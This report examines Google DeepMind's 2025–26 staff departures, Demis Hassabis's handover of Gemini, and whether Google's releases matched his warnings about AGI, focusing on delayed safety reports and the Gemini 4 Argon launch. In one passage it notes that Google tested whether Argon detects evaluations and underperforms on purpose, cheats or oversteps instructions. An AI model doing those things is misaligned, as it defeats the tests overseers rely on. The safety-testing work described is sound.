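- In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Mistral and Anthropic gained most from this, and Bergen had reported on both companies' growth in Europe.
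- Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

The comparison with Anthropic is somewhat unfair, because a young, fast-growing company has few people ready to leave. Zeki also relies on public information and may miss staff. Still, a fall from 12 to two is too large to blame on gaps in the data.

Staff told Nolan that people left for several reasons, including large cash offers, low morale and frustration that Google was behind. Anthropic and OpenAI could also offer shares before their planned stock market listings, an advantage Axios noted in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Google could hardly match that, however well Hassabis ran the laboratory. Bergen's article was too quick to assume that Google's success with a few counteroffers would last.

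### Why Hassabis gave up the job

When Hassabis became chairman in August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's models, the Gemini app and frontier research, while Hassabis was to keep advising on all three, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌AI一夜巨震，Gemini换帅，首席科学家带三个大牛出走创业* (2026), a Chinese summary of their memos. Reporters have explained the change in at least three ways.

Hassabis may have wanted the change. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that he had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year, that nobody forced him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. This fits his 2024 remark that management was not his passion.

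Other reporters emphasize speed and geography. A Bloomberg report, republished as The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), says researchers kept working on separate continents after the 2023 merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. Google now wanted its AI leaders together at its California headquarters. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* cites a dozen people who saw power moving there, along with the growing influence of Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Google disputed this and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy and its London base. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google also did not attribute the change to late models, although Pichai told staff in his memo that "we have to accelerate all this work".

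The third explanation is internal conflict. *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup* suggests that disputes over ethics contributed to the shakeup, along with pressure to speed up products. More than 580 employees had signed a letter against a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. None of the accounts shows that Hassabis lost his job because of the dispute.

Google made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect in June 2025, a year before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its first deadline, so the delays cannot have started the handover. They may well have determined when Google made it official, though. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to poor performance with a big reorganization, and thought the models' problems might have sped up the handover.

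The handover was therefore under way when Bergen and Purnell wrote their article, which does not mention Kavukcuoglu. Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* had already noted that Google took the lead on some important AI benchmarks under him. Hassabis may also deserve more credit. According to one account in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026), he demanded more control after the image failure of 2024 and got it. Bergen and Purnell were right that Google had consolidated its AI work under Hassabis, but they missed that Kavukcuoglu was increasingly running Gemini.

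Bergen does not appear to have written a follow-up. The Straits Times' copy of the Bloomberg report names no reporter, and its San Francisco dateline makes him an unlikely author.

### Gemini 4 and what survived of the account

Google's next chance to catch up was Gemini 4. Nolan reported that Google said it had begun training the model before the leadership change. In his August note to staff, Hassabis wrote of "great progress" on new models, including Gemini 4. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were focused on both. Albergotti estimated that Google's models were roughly six months behind the best at coding.

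Kavukcuoglu's promotion could explain only part of any improvement from Gemini 4, since he had already been overseeing Gemini for some time. The chips and cloud business that Bergen and Purnell described kept growing while Google's models fell behind, which gave the company time to fix its mistakes. In August Albergotti still thought Google was probably best placed to win the consumer AI race because of its computing power, existing users and control of Android. Bergen and Purnell's judgment that Google would not easily lose to OpenAI therefore still held after a bad summer, but their suggestion that Gemini 3 had settled whether Google was behind held up for only a few months.

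## Did Google's product schedule match Hassabis's warnings about AGI?

Bergen and Purnell's November 2025 article is about why Alphabet's shares were soaring, so it sensibly treats the AI race as a business contest and does not mention AGI or safety. But it leaves out that Hassabis had spent years warning about the technology he was racing to build, and that three months earlier 60 British lawmakers had accused his laboratory of breaking a safety promise.

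Bergen's January 2026 report from Davos, written with Amy Thomson, includes Hassabis's view of how far China trails the United States. That view is more about who is winning the race than whether the race is safe. Other journalists have reported Hassabis's warnings more fully.

### What Hassabis said and what Google released

In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told TIME's Billy Perrigo that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". That May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too.

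Hassabis made his most direct comments on the race in an interview with Axios in February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. He argued that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and he was not optimistic: "Just look at climate." The US and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Hassabis had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, but said everybody would have to come together, "hopefully, in time".

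Hassabis's statements in 2026 were forecasts more than warnings. On May 19 he closed Google's annual developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." The singularity usually means the point when machines improve so fast that people can no longer follow or control what happens. Hassabis told Semafor that he used the word for "the era that we're in". He said his team had debated the line "back and forth" before he decided to be open about his thinking on AGI. He pointed to AI agents that were starting to work and to faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. The remark was probably sincere, but it also suited the end of a two-hour product presentation.

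In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". A year earlier, his critics were quoting him as saying it might arrive within five years. Some of the difference is due to the passage of time, since a forecast of August 2030 would have been a little under four years away by October 2026. He had still brought the date forward by between one and two years.

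| Hassabis's statement | Nearest Google release | His role at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023: advises against moving fast and breaking things | Bard, announced February 6, 2023 | Ran DeepMind, while another part of Google built Bard |
| May 30, 2023: signs the statement on extinction risk | Gemini, which Google had said that month it was training, launched in December | Ran the laboratory that built it |
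| February 2025: warns that a race makes safety harder | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | Ran the laboratory that built it |
| May 19, 2026: "foothills of the singularity" | Gemini 3.5 Flash and many other products, the same day | Still chief executive, but handing over Gemini |
| October 2026: expects AGI in two to three years | Gemini 4 Argon, on general release from October 13, 2026 | Chairman, no longer in charge of Gemini |

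These pairs show a tension between what Hassabis said and what his employer did, but they cannot show that competition caused Google to ignore him. Google announces AI products so often that almost anything he said would fall within a few weeks of one. He did not control the first release in the table, and by the last he had given up running Gemini. He also did not ask Google to stop. The 2023 statement called for governments and others to take a risk seriously, and in Paris he asked for international rules.

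Choosing dates selectively can also make Google look good. Its Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules for testing whether its models could do severe harm. Google DeepMind lists the second version as published on February 4, 2025, days before the Paris summit, and the third on September 22, 2025, less than four weeks after the lawmakers' complaint. This timing doesn't show that the complaint led to the third version, which Google may well have been writing for months.

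Proof that competition drove Google's schedule would be something like a memo moving a launch forward because of a rival, or a test that managers cut short to meet a date. Love and Alba's report of an overruled risk evaluation at Google comes close to such proof for Bard. For the later models, the best evidence concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, because outsiders could check Google's conduct against written promises it had made.

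### The missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had made at least three sets of safety promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, traced them to the White House in 2023, the G7 later that year, and a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to test models for serious risks before deploying them, to "publicly report" the models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in the testing.

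Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report, saying that the model beat competitors on industry tests by "meaningful margins". Within days it gave the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and explained on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap". On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card once the model was ready for full production. TIME, which gives the fullest account, presented her explanation alongside the post on X. A release to every free user does not seem like the limited trial that Doshi described.

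The first model card came out on April 16, 22 days after the release. Reporters gave its length as either six or eight pages, and it had only a brief section on safety tests. Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On April 28, nearly five weeks after the release, Google added a 17-page document with specific results. In it, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

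In the May 9 version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one fuller technical report per model family, to follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. Fortune reported that one critic worried this policy would leave specialized versions of a model without separate results, even though a version adapted for cybersecurity, for example, might behave quite differently from the original. Google published a longer report in late June, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

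### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

On August 29, 2025 the British branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter to Hassabis. The 60 signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. Some sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, they called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also reminded Hassabis of his own forecast about AGI, and asked Google to do three things:

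- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whether or not Google calls it experimental
- publish a timeline for the safety reports of all future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Google also named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google told TIME that it gave the institute the model only after the March 25 release.

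Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The case on timing is weaker than the letter's signatories suggested, because they were asking for a timetable that the Seoul commitments apparently did not contain. Google did eventually publish its results, most of them well before the letter. On testing before deployment, Google could say that it had run its own tests first, and that the commitments called for independent evaluators only "as appropriate". That defense is reasonable but limited. Citing the government institute's tests was a weak answer, however, because they came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

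Google's record is worst on disclosing the role of outside testers. The commitments required a company to say whether governments had played a part, even if the answer was no. Google left the question open for about five months, even when journalists asked. It could have answered in a sentence without slowing a launch or helping a competitor.

Other companies also released AI products before publishing safety reports on them. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report for it in August. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group chose Google partly because DeepMind is in London. The letter is therefore a poor guide to which company behaved worst, though that doesn't change the facts about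 Google. Browne warned that if leading companies treated such promises as optional, the result could be "a dangerous race".

### How Google released Gemini 4 Argon

Google handled its next big models differently, publishing the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, the same month it released that model. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and harmful manipulation. It also includes a more exploratory look at whether a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend.

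Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30, 2026, as "rolling out soon". The news agency AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being. The first users were vetted security specialists, who got a version without the usual guardrails so that they could find and fix software flaws. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

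General release followed on October 13. Google posted Kavukcuoglu's announcement at 16:00 UTC. Two hours later, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, so the public got an account of Google's safety work on the same day as the model.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| First users | The public, March 25, 2025 | Vetted security specialists, from September 30, 2026 |
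| Wider release | All free users, within days | Developers, businesses and paying subscribers, October 13, 2026 |
| First safety document | April 16, 2025 | October 2026 |
| Length of detailed results | 17 pages, on April 28, 2025 | More than 90 pages |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers whether the model can tell that it is being tested and underperforms on purpose, and whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although the model was automating some parts of the work. Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years could still be right, but it was not based on a model that could already run Google's research.

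A change of heart does not explain all of this. גינזבורג (2026), in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, pointed out that the limited release came two days after President Trump gathered AI executives to sign a safety agreement. Google was also following a competitor, since Anthropic had given selected companies early access to its Claude Mythos model in April for much the same purpose. The wait lasted only 13 days. Reuters, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described Google as trying to regain ground after months of delays.

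### Did competition override caution?

The case that it did rests mainly on how little extra work caution would have required. According to Doshi, Google had finished its safety tests before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it only had to write up the results. It had the staff and money to do this, and had promised to. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, asked how much of Google's investment in AI went into public safety and how much into computing power. Hassabis had predicted this sort of failure six weeks earlier, when he told Axios that a race would make the technology harder to keep safe.

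But a missing report does not prove that Google skipped the tests, and no one has shown that it released a model it believed to be dangerous. Competition alone also does not explain the timing well, since it should have made Google least careful when it was furthest behind. Google instead disclosed least in March 2025, when it was boasting that it had the best model, and much more in October 2026, when it was trying to recover from a bad year. Pressure from governments and customers, or the example of other laboratories, must have mattered as well.

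Hassabis's remarks suggest a defense of staying in the race. "Powerful agentic systems are going to be built", he told Axios, because they will be useful to the economy and to science. If someone will build them anyway, a careful laboratory that drops out only leaves the decisions to less careful ones. A laboratory with a leading model can test the dangers first-hand, and governments will want to consult it when they write rules. On this view, Hassabis needed Gemini's releases to keep his influence, and he could warn about the race while competing in it without hypocrisy.

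The argument depends on the laboratory behaving better than its rivals once it leads. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a serious counterexample because Google had a leading model and had helped set the standard for disclosure, yet did no better than OpenAI had a month before. Argon is better evidence for Hassabis's side, though Google released it after he had stopped running the laboratory.

It is also possible that Hassabis wanted more caution and could not get it. Hodson described an agreement, made when DeepMind was sold to Google, that would give an ethics board control of any AGI the lab built. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other things, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google turned them down, and the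 talks ended that year. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, also covers the failed attempt to secure independent governance within Google.

That failure helps explain why Hassabis talks so much about international rules. He had already tried and failed to bind one company, and in the 2023 merger he accepted a larger job in a laboratory that was less separate from Google than before. The failure also weakens the argument for influence from within, because DeepMind's founders had scarce expertise and a parent company that badly wanted to keep them, yet they could not win a formal limit on Google's control.

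Even so, Hassabis's lack of power is a weaker excuse for not publishing a safety report on March 25 than for the race to release models. He could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing models, and he probably could not have kept Google out of the market for long. But his laboratory ran the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had the results, and he did not need a treaty to publish them.
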